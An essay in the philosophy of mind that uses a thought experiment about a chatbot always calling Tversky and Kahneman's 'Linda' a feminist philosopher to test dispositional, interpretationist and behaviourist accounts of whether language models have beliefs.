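# Does a chatbot that always says Linda is a feminist philosopher believe it?

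## The Linda case and the idea of a dispositional belief

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that compute how a given text is likely to continue. People talk about chatbots as they talk about one another, saying that a chatbot believes one thing or has forgotten another. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether such talk is ever literally true. Some hold that belief requires only a stable pattern of responses. Others say belief also requires the right sort of internal state behind the responses, and a more sceptical group thinks that a chatbot only predicts text or plays a character.

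Much of the disagreement concerns beliefs that the believer isn't thinking about at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes believing something as taking it to be the case, which requires no active reflection. An adult believes a vast number of things but can think about only a few at once. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is in France, and philosophers call this a dispositional belief. A chatbot that always gives the same answer to a question looks like a candidate for having one. A small test case is a chatbot that reads a short description of a woman named Linda and always answers that she is a feminist philosopher.

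### The original experiment

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave students short sketches of invented people, including Linda, and asked them to judge what else was likely to be true of each person. Linda is 31, single, and "outspoken and very bright". At university she majored in philosophy, cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations.

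The students ranked eight statements about Linda from most to least probable. Five described her as an elementary school teacher, a psychiatric social worker, an insurance salesperson, a member of the League of Women Voters, and a bookstore worker who takes yoga classes. The three that mattered were that Linda is active in the feminist movement, that she is a bank teller, and that she is both. The two psychologists had written the sketch to fit an active feminist well and a bank teller badly.

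Of 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89 percent ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. Training made little difference in this format: 90 percent of 53 graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course did the same, as did 85 percent of 32 doctoral students in decision science. When Tversky and Kahneman showed only these two statements, 85 percent of 142 undergraduates still chose the feminist bank teller.

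That ranking breaks the conjunction rule, which holds that P(A and B) is never greater than P(A). The rule is true because P(A) equals P(A and B) plus P(A and not B), and P(A and not B) cannot be less than zero. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the chance that Linda is a bank teller already includes the chance that she is a feminist bank teller.

Tversky and Kahneman thought the students were judging resemblance and reporting it as probability. A separate group of 88 undergraduates ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and 85 percent put the feminist first, the feminist bank teller next and the bank teller last. The average ranks for resemblance and probability correlated at 0.98.

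The students may instead have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case they made no error. The psychologists tried to rule out this reading with the wording "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57 percent of 75 students still rated the conjunction higher. When students were asked which statement they would bet on, 56 percent chose the conjunction. The lowest share, 36 percent, came from 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and who rated each statement on a nine-point scale. The sketch of Linda therefore has a strong influence on people's answers, though the right format and training together can weaken it considerably.

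People can also give an answer without believing it, and it isn't obvious what the students believed. Most of the untrained students made no attempt to defend their answers afterwards, and one who had just accepted the conjunction rule explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." But when 58 students saw an argument from resemblance next to the correct argument from the rule, 65 percent found the resemblance argument more convincing, which is hard to explain as a careless mistake.

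### The chatbot version

In the chatbot version, a user opens a new conversation, pastes in the sketch of Linda and asks what she is, without listing any options. The chatbot answers that Linda is a feminist philosopher. The user repeats this in new conversations that retain nothing from earlier ones, and the chatbot gives the same answer every time. This is a thought experiment, and the perfect consistency is stipulated, not observed in a real chatbot.

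"Feminist philosopher" was not among the eight statements. The closest was that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the sketch mentions philosophy only as her major. Many people study philosophy and then do something else for a living, so the sketch supports the "feminist" part of the answer quite well but the "philosopher" part poorly. By the conjunction rule, the chance that she is both can be no higher than the chance of the less likely part. Suppose, for illustration, that the sketch makes it 90 percent likely that Linda is a feminist and 5 percent likely that she is a philosopher. Then the chance that she is a feminist philosopher is at most 5 percent. It is lower still if the phrase means a specialist in feminist philosophy, as it often does.

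The chatbot has not made the students' error, however, because it has not ranked any statements. To break the rule, it would have to rate the conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. Finding out whether language models do this requires different tests, in which researchers vary the wording and ask about the parts separately.

The chatbot's answer goes beyond the evidence, but that doesn't settle whether the chatbot believes it, since people hold many beliefs on thin evidence. It does make the example more useful. If the chatbot had answered that Linda majored in philosophy, it might just have copied a phrase from the prompt. "Feminist philosopher" doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model must have added something, and we can ask what it added.

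### Dispositions, and how appearances can mislead

A glass on a shelf is fragile even when nothing is happening to it. Fragility is a disposition to respond to a certain stimulus, such as a knock, with a certain manifestation, such as shattering. On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. By that standard, the chatbot in the Linda case is disposed to produce the words "feminist philosopher" when someone supplies the sketch and the question.

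Outside interference is a problem for the simple analysis because it can make the conditional false when the disposition is present, or true when it is absent. Two of the stock examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) show how. A carefully packed glass will survive a knock, yet most people would say that it is as fragile as it was before it was packed. The packing *masks* the disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if struck within earshot of a man who hates styrofoam and tears the dish apart whenever he hears something hit it. The man is a *mimicker* because he makes the dish behave as if it were fragile.

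Both can happen with a chatbot. The company that runs it might add a standing instruction never to guess a stranger's occupation. The chatbot would then decline to answer, though the underlying model might be as disposed as ever to produce "feminist philosopher". Or the company might save money by storing the first reply to each common question and reusing it for everyone who asks later. The answer about Linda would then stay the same because of the storage system. A user who only counted answers could not distinguish this arrangement from a model that works out the same answer each time. A long run of identical answers is evidence of a disposition in the model, and pretty good evidence if one can rule out such arrangements, but it is not the disposition itself.

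Some philosophers, including Sungho Choi, would say that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, but is no longer disposed to break when struck. This disagreement matters little for the Linda case as long as the conditions are stated. The disposition at issue is the model's own, in a plain conversation, with no added instruction about Linda and no stored replies.

### Three things that sound alike

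A disposition to produce certain words is not enough for belief. Explaining what else is needed requires a distinction that philosophers draw between kinds of belief, and a second distinction that is easy to miss.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry thinks that plaid ties are hideous, though the thought seldom crosses his mind. He has the belief *occurrently* when it does and *dispositionally* the rest of the time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead calls a belief occurrent when its content is active, for instance in working memory, and standing, or dispositional, when the content is only stored. This definition assumes that beliefs are representations in the head, which is one theory of belief among several.

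A person can make an occurrent judgment without fully having the matching dispositional belief. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel 2008) considers someone who sincerely avows that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. The judgment is real when the person speaks, but the person's wider dispositions only partly fit it, and Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that the person believes in equality or that the person doesn't. This is possible because people manifest a dispositional belief in many ways, a point Schwitzgebel takes from Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's example, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tells others so without hesitating, tells himself so, and agrees when someone else mentions it. The Linda case, as defined, includes only one such manifestation, the answer to one question.

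The philosopher Robert Audi argued in 1994 for distinguishing a dispositional belief, which a person already has, from a *disposition to believe*, which is a readiness to form the belief when the question comes up. For example, a competent adult who has never added 245 and 382 would agree within a few seconds of being asked that the sum is 627. On Audi's distinction, she did not already believe this but was ready to form the belief. Her colleague who worked out the sum yesterday, and remembers the answer, already has the belief.

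Both women would say yes if asked, so that test cannot distinguish them. A similar problem arises in the literature on dispositions. Imagine a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live the instant anything touches it. Philosophers call the device a *fink*. It is true that the wire would conduct if touched, even though the wire is dead until the test changes it. Similarly, asking the woman who has never done the sum prompts the calculation that produces her belief. David Lewis proposed to handle finks by looking for an intrinsic property that the object has before the test and that joins with the stimulus to cause the result. Applied to belief, this would mean asking what each woman has before the question. The colleague has a stored result, while the other woman has a general skill at addition, which would serve as well for 246 + 382. If both lost the ability to add, only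 the colleague could still report 627 from memory.

Some cases are hard to classify. Hardly anyone has considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, yet most people would answer without hesitation. Researchers sometimes call such beliefs *tacit*, but it is debatable whether a tacit belief is already held or is only a readiness to form one very quickly.

Before the students in the 1983 experiment read the sketch of Linda, they had no view about her, only a readiness to form one. They had views about feminists and bank tellers, and a habit of judging by resemblance. After reading the sketch, a student could form an opinion of Linda and still hold it on the walk home, when it would be a dispositional belief in the ordinary sense. Whether a chatbot can retain an opinion in a similar way depends on how it works.

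### How a model arrives at an answer

A model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the model first turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the list for one token take in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "philosophy" in the sketch can reflect that Linda studied it. A small network then refines the result before the next layer. The model uses the final list for the prompt's last token to compute a *next-token distribution*, which gives a probability for every token that might come next. A separate procedure, the *sampler*, picks one token from the distribution, using settings such as temperature. The program adds that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating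 this until the answer is complete.

The probability of a whole answer is a product, P(token 1 given the prompt) × P(token 2 given the prompt and token 1), and so on to the end. Once the model has produced "feminist", it weighs "philosopher" only against other words that could follow "feminist". It may therefore give "philosopher" a high probability there, even if it would have given a low probability to "Linda is a philosopher" as an opening.

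The distribution is also over tokens rather than opinions. *Beliefs and Dispositions in Language Models and Ourselves* (2022) gives an example from an early GPT model. The prompt was a nonsense passage about polar bears, including the claim that they are more closely related to weasels than to other bears, followed by the words "The passage above is". The model gave "false" a probability of 86 percent, and "inaccurate" and "incorrect" 3 percent each. "Wrong" and a capitalised "FALSE" were also among the ten most likely continuations. For practical purposes, these five tokens all express the same judgment. Similarly, a chatbot that answered "a philosopher with feminist commitments" on some days would be giving nearly the same answer in different words.

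A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while people use the chatbot. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing a particular prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest in a footnote that the weights store a model's dispositional representations and the activations carry its occurrent ones. They leave open whether any of these representations are beliefs.

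Grace Helton has argued that a creature believes something only if it can revise the belief in the face of strong contrary evidence. She reasons that believers are obliged to revise in such cases, and that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot. A model with frozen weights can adjust to evidence that a user supplies within a conversation, but as Goldstein and Levinstein note of the models of 2024, nothing learned in that way carries over to other conversations. They conclude that Helton's argument could leave language models with occurrent beliefs and no dispositional ones. They add that people forget some of their beliefs too. That is a fair defence of short-lived beliefs, but it doesn't support crediting a model with a belief about Linda that lasts from one conversation to the next.

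### Where a belief about Linda could be

What the weights could contribute depends on what is in the prompt, and the Linda case has three versions in this respect.

If the prompt contains the sketch, the weights need only hold general associations that lead from a sketch like Linda's to "feminist philosopher", much as a skill at addition leads from 245 and 382 to 627. They need not hold anything about Linda herself. While the model processes the sketch, its activations may represent Linda as a feminist philosopher, and that would be the occurrent state, if there is one. The sketch and the answer stay in the text of the conversation, and the model draws on that text for every new token, so it can still write about Linda as a feminist philosopher twenty messages later. A lasting belief could therefore reside in an *instance*, meaning the model together with the text of one conversation.

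The belief would last only as long as the conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the idea that each session with a model produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. If so, a thousand conversations about Linda would produce a thousand short-lived agents with the same belief. We could instead attribute the belief to the model across all its conversations, but what persists across them looks much more like Audi's disposition to believe than a belief. The model resembles a person who works out the same sum every morning, gets 627 each time, and then forgets the answer.

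The general associations in the weights may themselves be a dispositional belief that women with Linda's history tend to be feminist philosophers. If so, the chatbot's constant answer would be a sign of a lasting belief, but one about a type of person. The answer seems to express a different belief, that *Linda* is a feminist philosopher.

If the prompt instead refers to the sketch without including it, say by asking about the Linda in the famous psychology problem, the details have to come from training. A model whose training text included the problem may well have a representation of this Linda in its weights before any user asks, and this is the closest the example comes to the ordinary belief that Paris is in France. But the published problem links Linda with feminism and bank telling, so a model with good recall has no obvious reason to call her a philosopher. If it does so anyway,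 it may have stored a garbled version of the problem. Or it may have stored the sketch accurately and inferred on the spot that she became a philosopher, in which case the weights hold a dispositional representation that she studied philosophy and only a readiness to conclude that she became a philosopher.

Even when the prompt includes the sketch of Linda, the chatbot could still be drawing on memory. The sketch is so well known that pasting it in may trigger what the chatbot learned about it in training. With an unfamiliar sketch of the same type of woman, under another name, the chatbot would have much less to recall.

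The last possibility is a prompt that tells the chatbot nothing about Linda except her name. A user asks what Linda does for a living, and the chatbot always answers that she is a feminist philosopher. The answer must therefore come from an association with the name in the weights. That association lasts, but it is unclear whom it is about. A belief that Paris is in France is about a particular city, whereas the name "Linda" alone might refer to the woman in the psychology problem, some real philosopher named Linda, or nobody, if training has left only a habit of following one word with certain others. Unless something settles whom the name refers to, the chatbot has a lasting disposition to produce a sentence but no definite claim to believe.

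Unless otherwise specified, "the Linda case" means the version with the sketch in the prompt. Of the three versions, this one least requires a stored belief about Linda to explain the answer, so whether the chatbot has a belief here depends most on whether answering consistently can amount to a belief by itself.

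## The view that a stable pattern of answers is enough

The best case for crediting the chatbot with a belief about Linda starts from how we learn what other people believe, which is by listening to them and watching what they do. We can tell that a colleague thinks the meeting is on Tuesday without scanning her brain, and if a scan did show something odd, we would still expect her to turn up on Tuesday. If behaviour is what we go on with other people, and much of what we care about, then perhaps to have a belief is simply to show the right pattern of behaviour, whatever goes on inside.

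Philosophers who identify belief with a pattern have in mind a much wider pattern than a disposition to say something when asked. That disposition is enough on the crudest version of the view, but a museum audio guide has it too. The guide names the same painter every time a visitor enters a picture's number, and nobody thinks it has views about painting.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

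In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) adopted Gilbert Ryle's idea that believing something means having many dispositions, and added dispositions to think and feel. He has since applied the account to chatbots in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. "Superficialism" is his name for the view that facts near the surface determine what someone believes, rather than brain states or low-level mental machinery.

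Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this has *behavioural* dispositions, such as saying so if asked and refusing to wear them. She has *phenomenal* dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as revulsion when she sees a pair. She also has *cognitive* dispositions to enter further mental states, such as a lower opinion of a friend's taste after seeing the friend wear them. On his account, the belief is nothing more than having this pattern of dispositions robustly across a wide range of situations.

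The dispositions hold only when other things are equal, and no finite list includes them all. The believer may keep quiet to spare a friend's feelings. If she wants to put off a suitor, she may wear plaid dungarees to dinner because she finds them hideous. Schwitzgebel counts her readiness to wear them for that reason as part of the belief.

The suitor example also shows why it is hard to define belief by behaviour. What a belief leads someone to do depends on what else she believes and wants. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach used this point against behaviourism, the view that mental states are nothing but dispositions to outward behaviour. In Block's version, from *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a man who wants an ice cream cone will take the one in front of him only if he realises what it is and has no stronger reason to refuse. We can't say what his desire will make him do without mentioning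 his other mental states, so the definition is circular.

To avoid defining cognitive states in terms of each other in a circle, Schwitzgebel uses a technique from David Lewis. We write down everything we take to be true about how beliefs, intentions, experiences and actions are connected, then replace each word for a cognitive state with "some state or other". The result describes a network in which only behaviour and experience are still named. A belief is whatever occupies a certain place in that network, so no single belief can be defined by a single disposition. The belief that Linda is a feminist philosopher would also have to be defined by its place in a network.

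Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do. Something in her brain causes these dispositions, but a person with a very different brain and the same dispositions would be just as extraverted. He thinks the same is true of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous.

### Why the machinery might not matter

Schwitzgebel gives three kinds of reason for leaving internal workings out of the account. One is that the account fits our judgments about cases. An alien whose internal workings are as different from ours as they can be might see an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoil, exclaim something in its own language, and think less of anyone who wears them. Most of us would say that it finds them hideous. Another creature might be built just like us but have no tendency to avoid dungarees, judge their wearers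 or agree with their critics, even though it isn't pretending. It seems wrong to say that this creature finds them hideous.

The pragmatic defence is that we want a word for belief because we want to know what people will do, feel and infer. Suppose philosophers reserved "belief" for creatures built like us, and called the same pattern in differently built creatures "schmelief". Trina, who is built like us, would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan, who is not, would schmelieve it. Anyone choosing a birthday present for either of them would want a word for what the two have in common, and that word would soon replace the other two in ordinary use. Schwitzgebel thinks this common pattern is what we meant, or should have meant, by "belief" all along.

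He also answers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who think beliefs are stored representations and have called his view unscientific. He replies that psychologists study extraversion without defining it by its neural basis. He adds that defining belief by human mental architecture would settle whether aliens and machines have beliefs before anyone had looked at what they do.

Krzysztof Posłajko, whom Schwitzgebel is partly answering, thinks the ordinary notion of belief is deeper than this, because people treat beliefs as stored states that cause actions. We say that a man took an umbrella because he believed it would rain. Schwitzgebel replies that we also say a glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition. That seems right, but the broader the disposition, the more informative such an explanation is. Calling the glass fragile is informative because it implies that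 the glass would probably also break if someone hit it with a hammer or dropped it on a stone floor. If the chatbot's "belief" about Linda were only a disposition to give one answer to one question, we would learn nothing new by citing the belief to explain the answer.

The pragmatic defence has a similar limit. When a friend says that Linda is a philosopher, we can safely assume the rest of the pattern, such as that the friend would be surprised to find Linda working behind the counter of a bank and wouldn't recommend her as a plumber. Our long experience of people justifies this assumption. We have less experience of chatbots, and they can answer one question well and the next very badly. So the same remark, repeated just as steadily, is weaker evidence of the wider pattern when it comes from a chatbot. This explains why the Linda case can look more like belief than its facts warrant, but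 it is no objection to Schwitzgebel's account of what belief is.

### Consciousness and the asterisk

For Schwitzgebel, a full belief includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, though the believer need not be having any now. A sleeper who believes that Paris is in France would be surprised if she woke and read that it had moved to Spain. A system that could never experience anything would lack this disposition.

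Schwitzgebel's argument for including experience again appeals to what we care about. We want to know what a friend thinks of our new boyfriend as well as what she will say about him. Suppose someone avoided plaid dungarees and criticised them freely but felt a secret delight whenever she saw a pair, or felt nothing and heard the sound of a trumpet instead. Most people would hesitate to say that she found them hideous. He expects people would disagree about whether she had beliefs if she had no inner life at all.

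Schwitzgebel treats such mixtures as in-between cases, much like the person who sincerely affirms racial equality but doesn't live up to it. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue against the account and call its success with in-between belief an "alleged" advantage. But if we accept Schwitzgebel's premises, a chatbot without consciousness would be at best an in-between believer, because it could match a large part of the pattern but would miss another large part.

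Schwitzgebel doesn't expect anyone to settle soon whether any chatbot is conscious. He reports that most scientists and most of the public think present systems are not conscious in any meaningful way, but he predicts that this agreement will break down and that no accepted test will replace it. Because people will still need to talk about what a chatbot is likely to say and do, he proposes the term *belief\** (pronounced "belief-star"). A system believes\* something if it has the right behavioural dispositions, together with any cognitive dispositions that one can describe in behavioural terms. The asterisk shows that the speaker takes no position on consciousness. David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" for a similar purpose.

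A system can therefore fully believe\* that Linda is a feminist philosopher while being at most halfway to believing it. But Schwitzgebel says he has no strong objection to a purely behavioural account, which wouldn't require experience, if it is defended on practical grounds. Someone who accepted such an account could say that the system believes the claim, without the asterisk.

### Five conditions, applied to Linda

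Schwitzgebel lists five conditions under which a language model might have a belief\* that P, where P is any claim. He says the conditions could be refined and extended. In the Linda case, P is the claim that Linda is a feminist philosopher.

1. The model consistently outputs P, or words to the same effect, when someone asks about P directly. The Linda case includes this by stipulation. The chatbot even does more than it needs to, since "consistently" leaves room for an occasional lapse.

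2. The model frequently outputs P, or text in line with P, when P is relevant to something else it is writing. Suppose that the user asks for a book to give Linda on her birthday. A chatbot with the belief\* would often take her profession into account. Nothing in the Linda case tells us whether this one would.

3. The model rarely outputs a denial of P, or text that would read as a claim of ignorance if a person had written it. The same holds for claims that plainly follow from P and the model's other beliefs\*. Here the chatbot is at real risk of failing. If the user asks whether the sketch reveals what Linda does for a living, the sensible reply is that it doesn't. A chatbot that gave this reply would be professing ignorance of something that it asserts whenever the question comes in another form.

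4. When P and other things that the model believes\* plainly imply a further claim, and that claim matters to what the model is about to write, the model commonly outputs the further claim or enters a state that makes it easier to output later. Say the user needs the names of all the philosophers in a group of six people that includes Linda. Her name should be on the list. The Linda case doesn't cover this either.

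5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against P comes in. If the user merely asks "Are you sure?", the chatbot should stand by its answer. If the user explains that Linda has worked in a bank since she graduated, it should give the answer up.

Each new conversation starts the model in the same state, with the same sketch and the same question. Getting the same answer every time therefore shows that one disposition is stable under one set of conditions. This isn't enough to establish that the chatbot meets the stability condition, because it doesn't show that the other dispositions exist, or that any of them would survive the next few messages. A thousand more new conversations would add very little.

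A chatbot that always gives the same answer about Linda thus meets one of the five conditions. The description of the case leaves open whether it meets the other four, though a chatbot this consistent might well meet some of them. We would have to measure real models to find out whether they do.

Schwitzgebel's verdict on the models he tried was mostly negative. When he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes declined to choose until he pressed it. On 11 March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, then worked out that the element must have atomic number 27 and said that this was iron. It then listed iron as number 26 and cobalt as number 27, and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel thought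 it was probably wrong to say that such a model had any belief\* about the positions of the two elements.

Those observations concern models that newer ones have replaced, and Schwitzgebel wrote that the situation was changing fast. Even then, he made an exception for common knowledge, such as the claim that Paris is the capital of France. Models were very stable on that claim and used it well in drawing further conclusions, which he thought was probably enough for belief\*. He doesn't want the standard to be too strict, since people are inconsistent too. He draws no sharp line between a model's beliefs\* and its unstable answers, and holds that an attribution only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand.

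That last point gives a little support to saying that the chatbot believes it. If the user only wants to predict what the chatbot will say when someone pastes in the sketch again, "it thinks she's a feminist philosopher" is good enough. For almost any other purpose, such as deciding whether to trust what the chatbot writes about Linda in a letter of introduction, attributing the belief would go beyond the evidence.

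Schwitzgebel expects that people will drop the asterisk anyway. He imagines a nursing robot that leaves a patient's pills in a drawer. Someone moves them while the robot is away. At pill time the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has moved the pills. He predicts that people will find it very hard not to say the robot believed they were there, and that the meaning of "belief" will shift with this usage until doubts about whether robots *really* believe sound like a philosopher's quibble. But the robot's supposed belief explains where it goes, what it says and why it calls for help, while the chatbot's supposed belief about Linda explains only one reply.

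### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists also think that behaviour settles what a system believes, but they require the behaviour to make sense as that of a rational agent. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Daniel Dennett, who held that any system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes a similar definition from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who also require the prediction to be good enough.

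Interpretationists always attribute beliefs and desires together. Robert Stalnaker's pair of definitions, which Goldstein and Levinstein apply to language models, makes the connection explicit:

- Believing that P means being disposed to do things that would generally get you what you want, whatever that is, if P and the rest of your beliefs were true.
- Desiring that P means being disposed to do things that would generally make P true if your beliefs, whatever they are, were correct.

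A man carries an umbrella on a dry morning, which would keep him dry if it rained. If he wants to stay dry, it makes sense to say he believes that it will rain. But if he carries the umbrella to look like a banker, we can't infer anything from it about his view of the weather.

So we have to ask what the chatbot might want when it answers the question about Linda. Several pairs of desire and belief would make the same answer reasonable:

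| What the chatbot wants | What it would have to believe |
| --- | --- |
| To tell the user the truth about Linda | Linda is a feminist philosopher |
| To mislead the user about Linda | Linda is something else |
| To give the reply that the user expects | The user expects "feminist philosopher" |
| To continue the text in a likely way | "Feminist philosopher" is a likely continuation |

Only one of these four pairs includes the belief that Linda is a feminist philosopher, and another includes the opposite belief. All four predict the same answer every time, so repeating the question cannot show which one is right.

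Observing more of the chatbot's behaviour would help to explain why it says Linda is a feminist philosopher. A chatbot that wanted to mislead people would presumably do so on other subjects too, so if it correctly tells users that Paris is in France and that cobalt is a metal, it becomes far-fetched to suppose that it wants to mislead them about Linda. It is harder to distinguish a chatbot that is trying to tell the truth from one that is trying to meet expectations, because users usually expect the truth. One test is for a user to hint that she thinks Linda is a bank teller. If the chatbot then calls Linda a bank teller, it was probably trying to fit in with the user all along.

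The assumption of rationality also creates a difficulty. As the earlier arithmetic showed, the sketch is only weak evidence that Linda is a philosopher. A rational agent that wanted to tell the truth, and had only the sketch to go on, would say that Linda is probably a feminist but that it can't tell what her job is. The chatbot's flat answer therefore fits poorly with the interpretation that it wants to tell the truth and believes what it says. The answer fits better if the chatbot wants to complete the portrait that the sketch seems to begin, and believes that the sketch's writer had a feminist philosopher in mind. On this interpretation the chatbot is sensible, but its belief is about the sketch. Interpretationists needn't insist on perfect rationality, and people do jump to conclusions about strangers. Still, if interpretationists are looking for the most rational agent behind the answer,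 they have some reason not to credit the chatbot with the belief that Linda is a feminist philosopher.

Dennett's test is also stricter than it may seem. Attributing beliefs and desires to a system is worthwhile when it lets us predict things we couldn't easily have predicted otherwise. *AI Wellbeing* discusses language agents, which are systems that combine a language model with a memory and the ability to act on plans. One of them has many separate conversations over a day, and a party gradually takes shape. Unless we suppose that the party is the agent's goal, we can say little about what connects the conversations or how the party came about. The Linda case has no comparable series of actions to connect. We can predict the chatbot's answer perfectly by assuming that it will repeat its last one, without attributing any belief to it.

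Chatbots do other things that seem to need more explanation. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) considers cases in which a model introduces a new name for something, such as part of a picture it has just drawn with typed characters. The name can't have inherited its reference from human texts, because no human text used it for that thing. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes Lederman and Mahowald's answer as interpretationist, meaning that the model has beliefs and intentions if the most manageable explanation of such behaviour attributes them to it. If that is right, it supports crediting the model with some mental states, but we would still need separate grounds for crediting it with a belief about Linda.

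### Taking ordinary talk at face value

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that all this theory comes too early. They begin with the claim that users can see ChatGPT understand questions, answer them, make suggestions and correct its mistakes. They then argue that anything that reliably answers a range of questions about a subject correctly has knowledge of that subject, and that it believes whatever it knows. They add that answering is an action, that actions come with intentions, and that intentions come with goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs and desires.

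Defenders of this view deny that we need a theory of understanding before we can say that a chatbot understands, because science rarely works in that order. Biologists found and studied frogs long before anybody could say what makes something a frog. Similarly, we can find out whether a woman called Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers chat with her, without waiting for linguists to agree on what a language is.

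They also think that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them, and would put our reliability well over 99 percent. Few of us, for example, have ever mistaken a refrigerator for something that thinks, or a neighbour for a machine. Huge numbers of users describe chatbots in mental terms while knowing that chatbots are not alive. On this view, that is a great deal of evidence that the descriptions are true, and we should accept them unless something counts against them.

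Millière and Buckner place this position close to interpretationism, but Cappelen and Dever treat talk as evidence of a mind and make no claim about what belief consists in. Talk is evidence in the way that Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is evidence that he committed murder. This makes their position harder to refute with an imaginary counterexample, just as the mere possibility that Jones picked up the knife innocently doesn't clear him.

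The weak point is the 99 percent figure. Until recently, nearly everything that could hold a conversation was a person. Someone who followed the rule "if it converses, it has a mind" would have been right almost every time without detecting minds, and the rule would fail as soon as someone built a mindless thing that converses. Cappelen and Dever consider a version of this worry and point out that we readily ascribe minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. But most of those creatures talk or behave as if they had plans, so they don't show whether we are detecting minds or only responding to behavior.

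The only sizeable earlier test was ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and turning the user's sentences into questions. Block recalls that its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had a secretary who asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Cappelen and Dever answer that such illusions didn't last, and they cite a company vice-president who lost patience with ELIZA after four of its sentences. Their point is fair for ELIZA but less reassuring for programs that companies train on enormous amounts of human writing, since the training reproduces the signs by which we normally recognise a mind.

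Even if we accept the argument, it doesn't show that the chatbot believes Linda is a feminist philosopher. The link from correct answers to knowledge doesn't help here, because the chatbot answers only one question and Linda is an invented person about whom no further facts exist. That leaves only the ordinary remark that the chatbot "thinks" Linda is a feminist philosopher. But the impressive record that Cappelen and Dever cite is for telling whether something has a mind, and people are much worse at telling exactly what it believes. No one doubted that the students in the original experiment had minds, but psychologists have argued for decades over what they believed about Linda.

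### A machine that looks up its answers

Block designed a counterexample to every view that the right behaviour is enough. He aimed it at a behavioural definition of intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason, but it works just as well against a behavioural definition of belief.

Block imagines a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. The number of conversations that two people could type in that time is vast but finite, because the words and the time are limited. Programmers pick out every conversation in which at least one party's remarks always make sense, and record them all on tape. To keep those remarks in character, they might give the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types the next line. After the user's second sentence,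 it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine can respond sensibly to anything the user types, yet Block thinks that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

Because this machine chooses at random, it might call Linda a feminist philosopher on Monday and a social worker on Tuesday. But Block also describes a variant in which the programmers write just one reply to each thing the user might say at each point. If Aunt Bertha would have said "feminist philosopher", the variant gives that answer in every fresh conversation, exactly as in the Linda case. If the programmers were careful, the variant would also use the claim when it is relevant, draw the right consequences and give way to new evidence, so it would meet all five conditions for belief\*.

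A dispositionalist might object that nobody could build Block's machine. If the user had a thousand sensible options at each of 27 turns, the machine would need 10^81 branches, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good answer for Cappelen and Dever, who claim only that sensible talk is strong evidence of a mind. It is less helpful to someone making a claim about what belief is. Schwitzgebel himself illustrates behaviourism with a creature made of solid balsa wood that acts just like a person. He notes that it doesn't matter whether physics allows this, since the question is what the concept of belief permits. By that standard, Block's machine is a fair example.

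*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Block anticipated two suggestions about where the fault in that behaviour might lie. To the suggestion that the machine fails when its tape runs out, he answered that the programmers could prepare for a conversation of any given length. To the suggestion that it knows nothing of what happened after the programmers finished, he answered that a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years can still think.

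Schwitzgebel's account provides a better reply, which gives separate verdicts on belief and belief\*. Block's machine presumably has no experiences, so it lacks the felt part of the pattern, and on Schwitzgebel's view it is at best an in-between believer. That partly explains why it strikes us as empty. If it meets the conditions, it does believe\* that Linda is a feminist philosopher, but that only means that we can rely on it to talk and infer accordingly, which is true. The reply is consistent, but it attributes all of the emptiness to missing experience, whereas Block thinks that the machine would be thoughtless simply because of where its answers come from.

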